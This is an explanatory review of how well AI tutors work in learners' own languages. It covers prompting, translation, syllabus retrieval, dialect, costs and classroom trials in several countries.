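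English instructions have a clearer effect on whether a tutor gives away answers, at least for a small tutor. Tonga and colleagues told the tutors not to reveal the solution, then searched the hints for the final number. In low-resource languages, Llama 3.1 8B included it in 4.7% to 8.3% of cases with instructions in the learner's language. With English instructions and a hint in the learner's language, the rate was 0.5% to 1.2%. The larger tutor stayed at about 2% or below in both cases. English instructions, which Gupta and colleagues also used in their tests of other languages, are a sensible starting point for a small model.

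### Asking for steps or code

Prompts can also change how a model solves a problem. *Does Math Reason the Same Across Languages?* (Colbus and Hosseini-Kivanani, 2026) compares three prompts for Qwen3-32B, which ask it to give only the answer, to reason step by step, or to write a short Python program that prints the answer. For the last two methods, the table shows the majority answer from five attempts. SVAMP is a set of arithmetic word problems, and CollegeMath uses advanced textbook exercises.

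| Test | Method | English | German | French | Luxembourgish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Answer only | 78.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| GSM8K | Step by step | 87.5% | 71.2% | 69.1% | 51.5% |
| GSM8K | Program | 69.3% | 70.3% | 68.5% | 44.7% |
| SVAMP | Answer only | 81.6% | 72.2% | 74.3% | 44.2% |
| SVAMP | Step by step | 87.0% | 76.9% | 74.9% | 68.6% |
| SVAMP | Program | 66.2% | 73.9% | 71.9% | 64.6% |
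| CollegeMath | Answer only | 41.6% | 41.0% | 38.4% | 31.1% |
| CollegeMath | Step by step | 38.2% | 40.0% | 39.9% | 35.6% |
| CollegeMath | Program | 56.6% | 48.7% | 51.9% | 42.1% |

Prompting the model to reason step by step cut the gap between English and Luxembourgish from 44.6 to 36.0 points on GSM8K and from 37.4 to 18.4 on SVAMP. Voting across several attempts may account for some of this, since the answer-only figures appear to come from single attempts. On CollegeMath, having the model write programs gave the best results in all four languages but widened the gap from 10.5 to 14.5 points. A developer who picks the most accurate prompt can therefore widen the gap between languages.

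Luxembourgish consistently ranked last in Colbus and Hosseini-Kivanani's results, but the order of the other languages varied. They describe a stable order, with English first and German and French close together, yet German beat English in three of the nine rows. In two of those rows, this happened because the model's English accuracy fell when it had to write programs. Some of the programs had syntax errors or never printed an answer, and these were marked wrong.

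The researchers used DeepL, a machine translation service, to translate the problems into German, French and Luxembourgish, then edited them lightly and checked only some. Part of the Luxembourgish gap may come from those translations. The remedy also takes longer in Luxembourgish, where it is needed most. A single step-by-step answer on GSM8K took about 7.6 seconds in Luxembourgish, compared with 5.7 in English, and voting multiplies the number of tokens.

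### Working through English

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested translation more directly in *No One Fits All*. They gave DeepSeek-V3.1 questions from Global-MMLU either unchanged or after the model had translated them into English.

| Language | Original question | Translated into English first |
|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 61.6% |
| Swahili | 71.7% | 79.2% |
| Sinhala | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Bengali | 79.9% | 83.0% |
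| Hindi | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| Spanish | 86.4% | 86.8% |
| Chinese | 86.4% | 86.0% |

Averaged over the ten languages tested, translation added 9.2 points, but more than half of that came from Korean, where the score rose from 36.1% to 84.8%. Without Korean, the average gain is 4.9 points. Wu and colleagues suspect that the Korean gain was so large because the model had been trained on too little Korean. But far more text exists in Korean than in Yoruba, so a problem with the format of the answers seems more likely.

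Translation raised accuracy from 53.2% to 67.3% even for the worst-translated tenth of the questions. However, Global-MMLU favours translation because it began as an English test. Translating a Yoruba version back into English partly restores the original question, which may have been in the model's training data. A pupil's own question has no English original, so it lacks this advantage. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which prompting in the native language worked better on questions tied to a culture.

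Choosing between the two methods for each question improved accuracy only slightly. In Yoruba, at least one method gave the right answer to 72.8% of questions. A small program that learned to choose between them reached 63.7%, only 2.1 points more than always translating, and it needed both answers before it could choose. Translation can improve scores much less for the strongest models of late 2026, which score almost as well in Yoruba as in English.

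Many models work in English without a separate translation step. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, had open reasoning models reason either in English or in the language of the question. Reasoning in English usually produced more correct answers, especially for low-resource languages and graduate-level science. But when one Qwen model reasoned in English about school mathematics, mistranslation explained 77% of its wrong answers to questions in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o-mini classified the errors, and it agreed with human annotators on only 77% of a sample.

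In one Hindi problem, Mike has three pen pals who each send him two five-page letters a week. He writes back the same amount, at six minutes a page. When the model reasoned in Hindi, it calculated six letters, 30 pages and 3 hours. When it reasoned in English, it interpreted the sentence about the letters as meaning two in total and answered 2 hours. The Hindi sentence says only that "they" send two letters every week, so the translation that produced the Hindi question may be partly at fault.

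Training can reduce the advantage of reasoning in English. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine small models by rewarding correct answers, with an extra reward for reasoning in English or in the language of the question. In the languages used for training, English reasoning scored an average of only 1.3 to 4.1 points higher, depending on the model. The advantage was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. Earlier studies that made models reason in the question's language, mainly through prompts, had found losses of 10 points or more.

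*MET* (2026) found a smaller loss in moral reasoning, where forcing a small Qwen model to reason in the native language lowered its score by 2.17 points on average. Training then improved both its score and its use of the language. If a teacher needs to read the model's working in Telugu, training can provide that with less loss of accuracy than prompting.

### Looking up the syllabus

Retrieval addresses a different problem, since a model can be fluent in a language and still not know what a class is studying. Wahid, Nadim and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Curriculum-Aligned Multiple-Choice Questions for Malaysian Secondary Mathematics*, used it to write questions in Malay about rational numbers. Their program splits 84 pages of teachers' notes into short passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does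 the same for the request. The program then compares the vectors:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in the two vectors, and |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1. The program places the closest passages in GPT-4o's prompt, and GPT-4o writes the question.

Wahid and colleagues produced 100 questions with each of four methods. They measured how similar each question was to Malaysia's one-page teaching plan, and counted a question as valid if a second program could find relevant text in the plan and give a plausible answer.

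| Method | Similarity to the teaching plan | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the topic, fixed output format | 0.58 | 15% |
| Prompt with the topic only | 0.55 | 12% |
| Retrieval with standard software | 0.86 | 92% |
| Retrieval with custom splitting | 0.89 | 96% |

These measures show a real improvement, but they are strict on ordinary questions. One topic-only question asks for 5 + (−3), and the plan explicitly includes adding and subtracting integers. No teachers reviewed the questions, but a teacher would probably accept far more than 12% of such questions. The retrieval questions sometimes mention an example from the notes, which brings their wording closer to the course but makes them useless to a pupil without the notes.

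Custom splitting kept each worked example whole, so that a passage would not end before the explanation. With 100 questions per method, the 4-point difference in validity could be due to chance. *TeachMateGPT* (2026), which generates science questions in Bangla from Bangladesh's Class 8 textbooks, handles the same problem by linking neighbouring passages so that a search can continue from one to the next.

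The Malaysian comparison left out the simpler option of pasting the relevant line of the syllabus into the prompt. *COGENT* did this to generate reading passages based on American science standards for grades 1 to 5. It divided the standards into 29 concepts and 79 core ideas, each with learning outcomes. The prompt gives the model one set of these, along with a topic, a length and a reading level.

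For the topic "Why do birds migrate?", a plain prompt produced a passage about birds seeking food and better weather. The syllabus prompt included the idea that habitat changes affect the organisms living there, and the resulting passage also explained that houses and cities take away birds' resting places and that people create refuges for them.

The syllabus prompt raised the alignment score from 4.08 to 4.62 on a scale of 1 to 5, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the three models that wrote the 711 passages. In a second comparison, on the topics of 50 human-written passages, the plain prompt scored 3.23, the human writers 3.49 and the syllabus prompt 4.15. Six experienced teachers who reviewed 15 passages also rated the syllabus versions best for alignment. All the material was in English, so *COGENT* supports putting the syllabus in the prompt but can't show how well that works in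 Telugu.

Retrieval does not make up for a weak model. *Acharya 2.0* (Parida, Dhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Hindi tutor that searches Indian textbooks for classes 1 to 12 and gives three passages to a small Mistral model fine-tuned on Hindi. On scales from 0 to 1, the tutor scored 0.48 for faithfulness (how far the passages support the reply) and 0.28 for the relevance of the passages. Some fluent replies were factually wrong. Parida and colleagues did not test the tutor without retrieval, so it is unknown how much retrieval contributed.

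In *Gurukul AI*, Narang, Gosai and Singh (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 18,720 questions and answers based on India's national textbooks, then added retrieval. Removing retrieval lowered the replies' similarity in meaning to the reference answers by 13%, and a measure of shared wording by 6% to 8%. Retrieval evidently adds something that fine-tuning on the same curriculum does not. But the researchers did not test retrieval with the original Llama, which they would need to do to show whether retrieval could replace the training.

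### Costs, upkeep and lost meaning

Writing a prompt costs almost nothing, while training needs examples that someone has to write and check. Retrieval and translation avoid most of that expense but add a cost to every question. Narang and colleagues' tutor retrieves five passages of about 4,000 characters each, which adds about 5,000 tokens in English at roughly four characters per token. The same content in Telugu would take about 9,700 tokens with GPT-5's tokenizer. For a tool with many users, fine-tuning a small model could eventually cost less.

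A retrieval system is easier to keep up to date than a fine-tuned model. When a ministry changes a textbook, the developer replaces the stored passages, whereas a fine-tuned model may keep teaching the old edition. The new book still needs preparation. Parida and colleagues had to correct spelling and punctuation by hand after software converted the textbook pages to text. Prompts need upkeep too, because a new model may work best with a different prompt.

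Translating a pupil's question into English and the reply back creates two chances for error. If 5% of questions and 5% of replies lose something important, and the errors are independent, nearly 10% of exchanges go wrong. A correct translation can also use a different mathematical term from the pupil's textbook. Retrieving passages from the Telugu edition would give the model the right term, but if the tool has already translated the question into English, it has to match an English query to Telugu text.

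Tools that use retrieval and translation can still need a lot of human work. *Shiksha Copilot*, the lesson-planning tool in Karnataka, combined retrieval from textbooks with translation from English into Kannada, and 1,043 teachers used it. Reviewers rated 96% of 7,744 sections of the English plans suitable for class without changes, but the learning objectives behind the plans needed far more work. For a lesson on the reflection of light, the tool listed basic definitions and left out image formation and types of mirror, although it had the textbook.

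The Kannada plans needed extensive language editing, even though the developers had fine-tuned the translation model on textbook sentences and educational terms. Translation did not replace training in this case, because the translation model needed training too. The reviewers' records covered 965 English plans but only 26 Kannada plans.

Dialect is harder still, because a translation program may change the meaning of a question before it reaches the tutor. If the program turns "She be studying" into "She is studying", it loses the habitual sense, that she studies regularly. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a performance gap remained after dialect was rephrased in standard English, and translation from less documented dialects can be worse.

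*INDIC-DIALECT* (Sharma, Ravikiran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Sirmouri, which is spoken in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh. Gemini translated a sentence meaning "Do you have pets?" as "Do you have any such animal with you?", while ChatGPT translated it as a question about whether the person had ever kept an animal. A similar shift of tense in a word problem could change the answer.

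One paper's best system for translating dialect into standard Hindi or Odia first replaced words using a dictionary, then gave both that version and the original sentence to a model fine-tuned on dialect translations. It scored 61.3 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The paper gives the baseline as 23.4 in one place and 46.5 in another, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The system relied on 13,000 sentence pairs that native speakers had written and checked, so a school that wants to translate its pupils' dialect may first need someone to collect training data for it.

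## Do learners learn more when the tool works in their language?

Nobody knows yet whether learners learn more when an AI tutor works in their language, because no published trial seems to have given pupils the same tutor in different languages and compared how much they learned. AI tutoring programmes have raised test scores in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, but those programmes apparently worked in English.

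### From a better answer to a better test result

A model's accuracy in Telugu doesn't measure how much pupils learn from its answers. *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* (2026) describes a tutor that developers at MIT built for computing courses. It takes questions in Mandarin, replies in Mandarin and English, and can add a glossary of technical terms. The developers tested it on 91 posts from a course forum and judged 83.5% of its answers correct and helpful. This test is useful, but it can't show whether students understood the course better.

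A better answer from the tool leads to a better test result only if the pupil uses the tool, understands the reply, and remembers enough to solve a similar problem alone. If the exam is in another language, the pupil also has to recognise the same idea in that language. IDinsight's *Can AI strengthen foundational learning in African classrooms* recommends checking a similar sequence of steps, starting with whether the model performs as expected, then whether people engage with it, whether it changes teaching, and whether pupils learn more.

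Most research on language gaps makes only the first of these checks. Evidence on the others comes mainly from trials that did not vary the language, and it shows how easily the benefit can be lost. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor built into the practice website Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Almost all the pupils tried it, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the same gain as from Khan Academy practice without AI. Translating a tutor that pupils rarely consult would probably achieve little, unless the language was the reason they ignored it.

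A better model may not produce more learning either. *StudentBench* (2026) compared 13 AI tutors for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Among the 285 students who started with the highest mathematics scores, the differences in learning between tutors were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). With so few students per tutor, the study could easily have missed real differences.

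### Trials with real pupils

In June and July 2024, the World Bank ran an after-school programme in Benin City, in Edo State, Nigeria, that taught English, apparently in English. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) does not state the language of the chats, but the lessons followed Nigeria's English curriculum, and the paper describes no version in a local language.

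Pupils aged about 15 worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, for up to twelve 90-minute sessions. Teachers supplied the opening prompts, which included local names and customs, and walked around to help. The pupils who won places by lottery scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who didn't. On the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year, the difference was 0.21 standard deviations.

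The comparison group had only its ordinary classes, so the gain combines the effects of the chatbot, the teachers' help and up to 18 extra hours of English. Of the 1,328 pupils in the lottery, 36% of the winners and 50% of the others missed the final test. The effect remained positive when De Simone and colleagues accounted for the distortion this could have caused. When they left out the largest school, the overall effect fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

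Other trials have studied mathematics teaching. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on one in Sierra Leone. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues tested Rori, a tutor that pupils in Ghana used through WhatsApp, in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*. Rutatola, Ren and colleagues used a Swahili-speaking robot in Tanzania in *A Tale of Two Tutors* (2026). The table compares the effects of these trials with those of the Nigerian trial, in standard deviations.

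| Country | Subject | Pupils | Language of the tool | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | English | 759 took the final test | Apparently English | Ordinary classes, no extra sessions | 0.24 |
| Sierra Leone | Mathematics | 1,423 tested before and after | Apparently English | Ordinary mathematics lessons | 0.26 |
| Ghana | Mathematics | About 500 | Not stated | Ordinary classes, no tutor in study periods | 0.36 |
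| Tanzania | Mathematics | 26 | Swahili | None | Scores rose, but no estimate against a comparison group |

The Sierra Leone trial makes the fairest comparison, because Gemini replaced half of the mathematics lessons instead of adding to them. Google makes Gemini, but an outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used it. The estimated effect of 0.26 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile, though the 95% interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. The gain came entirely from grade 8. In grade 7, pupils who used Gemini did slightly worse than those who didn't.

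Google also tested the pupils' English reading beforehand. If the tool's language had held weak readers back, better readers should have gained more, but they did not. The estimated effect fell by 0.03 for each standard deviation of reading skill (interval about −0.15 to 0.09), but rose by 0.20 for each standard deviation of mathematics skill.

English may still have been an obstacle. Pupils shared devices, and teachers often paired a strong pupil with a weak one, so a poor reader may have had a partner who could explain the screen. In interviews afterwards, 11 teachers described problems with reading or writing, such as questions in English too garbled for Gemini to answer well. One teacher recalled that Gemini had offered to explain the laws of indices in "Creo" and then did so, presumably meaning Krio, the country's most widely spoken language. The trial did not measure whether the pupils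 who got that explanation learned more from it.

Only the Tanzanian tutor is known to have taught in an African language throughout. The robot used GPT-3.5 to explain place value, for example that the 3 in 1,324 stands for hundreds. The model sometimes called the ones place *kitengo*, which means a unit in the sense of a department, instead of *mamoja*, so Rutatola and colleagues added a small dictionary of the correct terms to the prompt. Learners scored significantly higher on a test after the session than on a similar one before it. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the gain could come from practice on the first test, and the same lesson in English might have worked as well or better.

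Not every trial found a benefit. *Five recent AI tutoring studies* summarises one at an Italian technical school, where 76 students took an English course and half of them discussed their homework with GPT-4. The effects were small and not statistically significant. With so few students, the trial would probably have missed an effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, so it doesn't contradict the Nigerian result.

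### The missing comparison

*Inclusive Mobile Learning* (2026) describes a mobile course that provides the closest thing to a comparison of languages. Learners who used Leb Lango, a language of northern Uganda, averaged 58% on weekly tests and 54% on practice tasks. Those who used a hybrid of languages averaged 61% and 58%. Learners apparently chose the language themselves, so the hybrid group may have been more confident or better at English from the start. The analysis adjusted for schooling and first-week scores, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

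Trials now under way may not settle the question either. *Learning with Machines* (Chen et al., 2026) is a registered trial of the Chinese chatbot Doubao in eight rural middle schools. *The Impacts of AI Tools for Instruction on Learning* (Biehl et al., 2026) is a registered trial of three mathematics platforms in 400 schools in the Dominican Republic. Neither summary mentions comparing languages.

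One reason for the shortage may be size. Two versions of a tutor probably differ less in their effects than a tutor and no tutor, and small differences are hard to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a real effect,

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × standard error

The Sierra Leone trial had 48 classrooms and a standard error of 0.115, so it could reliably detect effects of about 0.32 or larger. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between an English and a Krio version would take roughly ten times as many classrooms, or about 500.

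Software makes it easier to assign languages to individual pupils, since a school can set half of a class's tablets to another language but can't easily teach half of the class in it. Individual assignment would reduce the number of pupils needed to about 3,100, or fewer if the analysis adjusts for earlier test scores. The trial would need to test every pupil in both languages, since a test in only one could favour the pupils who had practised in it.

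### Teaching in the first language without AI

Research on ordinary teaching gives some reason to expect a benefit. The usual theory, as Roy and Roy (2026) explain in *Structural Silence*, is that working memory is limited, so decoding an unfamiliar language leaves less of it for the subject. They cite a 2017 experiment by Roussel and colleagues in which 294 university students learned less from material in a foreign language than from the same material in their own. In a 2018 study by Soosai Raj and colleagues, students whose strongest language was not English learned a programming topic better from lessons in English and Tamil than from lessons in English alone.

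Results from schools are more mixed. In Cameroon, Laitin, Ramachandran and Walter (2019) studied a programme that taught pupils in Kom, the local language, instead of English for the first three years. Its pupils did much better in mathematics and even in English, and were still ahead two years after switching to English. Ethiopia moved much of its primary teaching into local languages after 1994, and Ramachandran (2017) linked the change to better reading.

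Other experiments found little or no advantage. In the United States, Slavin and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned Spanish-speaking children to start school in Spanish or in English, and by fourth grade the two groups read English about equally well. In Kenya, Piper and colleagues (2018) compared versions of a teaching programme with and without reading lessons in the mother tongue. The mother-tongue lessons brought no extra benefit in English or Kiswahili, and mathematics scores were somewhat lower. This may be because the extra lessons took time from other subjects, which a tool that only changes its language would not do.

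These results apply only partly to software. Changing a school's language of instruction affects teachers, textbooks and several years of lessons, while a tutoring tool may be used for only an hour or two a week. Pupils who speak a language at home may never have learned to read it, so they might need audio instead of text. A model may also be less accurate in the local language than in English, whereas a human teacher usually knows the local language well.

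A pupil benefits only from replies that are both correct and understandable. If the two are independent,

useful replies = share that are correct × share the pupil understands

Suppose a small model is right 95% of the time in English and 85% in Telugu. A pupil who understands 60% of the English replies and 90% of the Telugu ones would get useful help from 57% of the replies in English and about 77% in Telugu. A classmate who understands 95% of the English replies would get useful help from about 90% of them, and so would do better in English. The better language can therefore differ between pupils in the same class. As models' accuracy in Telugu approaches that in English, more pupils would be better off with Telugu.

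Tonga and colleagues' simulated students often gained most from hints in English, but they can't show where a child's balance lies.

### Which languages people use with chatbots

If people avoid chatbots in their own language because the answers are poor, better models could increase use. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examined 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. The 54,841 users came from 227 countries and territories, and all had returned to the chatbot several times. In two-thirds of these places, most users used it mainly for schoolwork.

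Daepp and Slaughter compared how often people used each language with the average score of 15 models on MMLU-ProX, a harder, multilingual benchmark based on MMLU. Languages that scored below about 65 were rarely used, usually less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that score, use rose with accuracy. African languages were almost absent, and the five that had scores averaged 41.3. In Africa and Asia, the share of users who mostly wrote in English was higher than the estimated share of people who know English.

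The pattern fits the idea that better quality leads to more use, but it could have other explanations. Languages with high scores also tend to have richer speakers, better keyboards and more people online. Early users may have been unusually good at English. Much of the use was for schoolwork, which in many African countries is in English or French, so a pupil who copies a homework question into the chatbot will use the language of the worksheet even if the model is good at Yoruba.

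The sampling may also exaggerate the pattern, because Daepp and Slaughter took at most 250 users from each country. If half of all sampled users wrote in English, a language spoken in only one country could not reach 1% of English's total even if every sampled user there wrote in it. The cap can't explain the whole pattern, since Arabic is an official language in more than 20 countries and still fell below 1%.

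Daepp and Slaughter make no causal claim, and they note that models have improved since 2024. As a better test, they suggest checking whether use of a language rises after a new model improves greatly in it. A rise only in such languages would be much stronger evidence than the 2024 pattern. Even then, as the Khanmigo results suggest, more use would not necessarily mean more learning.

### When pupils and families prefer English

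Some families want a tool in English even if their children would understand another language more easily, because exams and jobs require English. Azam, Chin and Prakash (2013) estimated that men in India who speak fluent English earn 34% more per hour than similar men who speak none. In the 1980s, Morocco replaced French with Arabic as the language of secondary teaching, but employers kept using French. Angrist and Lavy (1997) found that schooling raised wages by much less after the change, mainly because pupils left with weaker written French.

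The same reasoning applies to the standard variety of a language. A pupil in Cairo may find an explanation in Egyptian Arabic easier to follow, but has to write the exam in Modern Standard Arabic.

Students may also choose English. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) studied multilingual students talking to chatbots, and 19 of the 20 students in a comparison group preferred English at university. Across all the chats, only 1.6% to 3.2% of messages mixed languages. But these were university students, and all 20 in the comparison group had come from elsewhere to study, so their preferences may differ from those of a ten-year-old at a village school.

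By contrast, Roy and Roy argue that rural pupils in Bangladesh who know little English can't get real access to a subject without explanations in Bengali. Edwards (2025) similarly argues in *Why AI can't transform classrooms until it learns local languages* that AI has had limited impact in poorer countries because most models don't understand local languages. The trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone show that pupils can gain without a local-language tool, but not how much more they might have gained with one.

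A tool can combine languages, for example by explaining lowest common multiples in Telugu, giving the English term beside the Telugu one, and finishing with a practice question in the language of the exam. The MIT tutor does something similar with its bilingual replies and glossary. A survey could mislead schools choosing a language, because families who have seen only poor Telugu tools may ask for English for that reason alone. The results would be more reliable if pupils first tried good versions in both languages.
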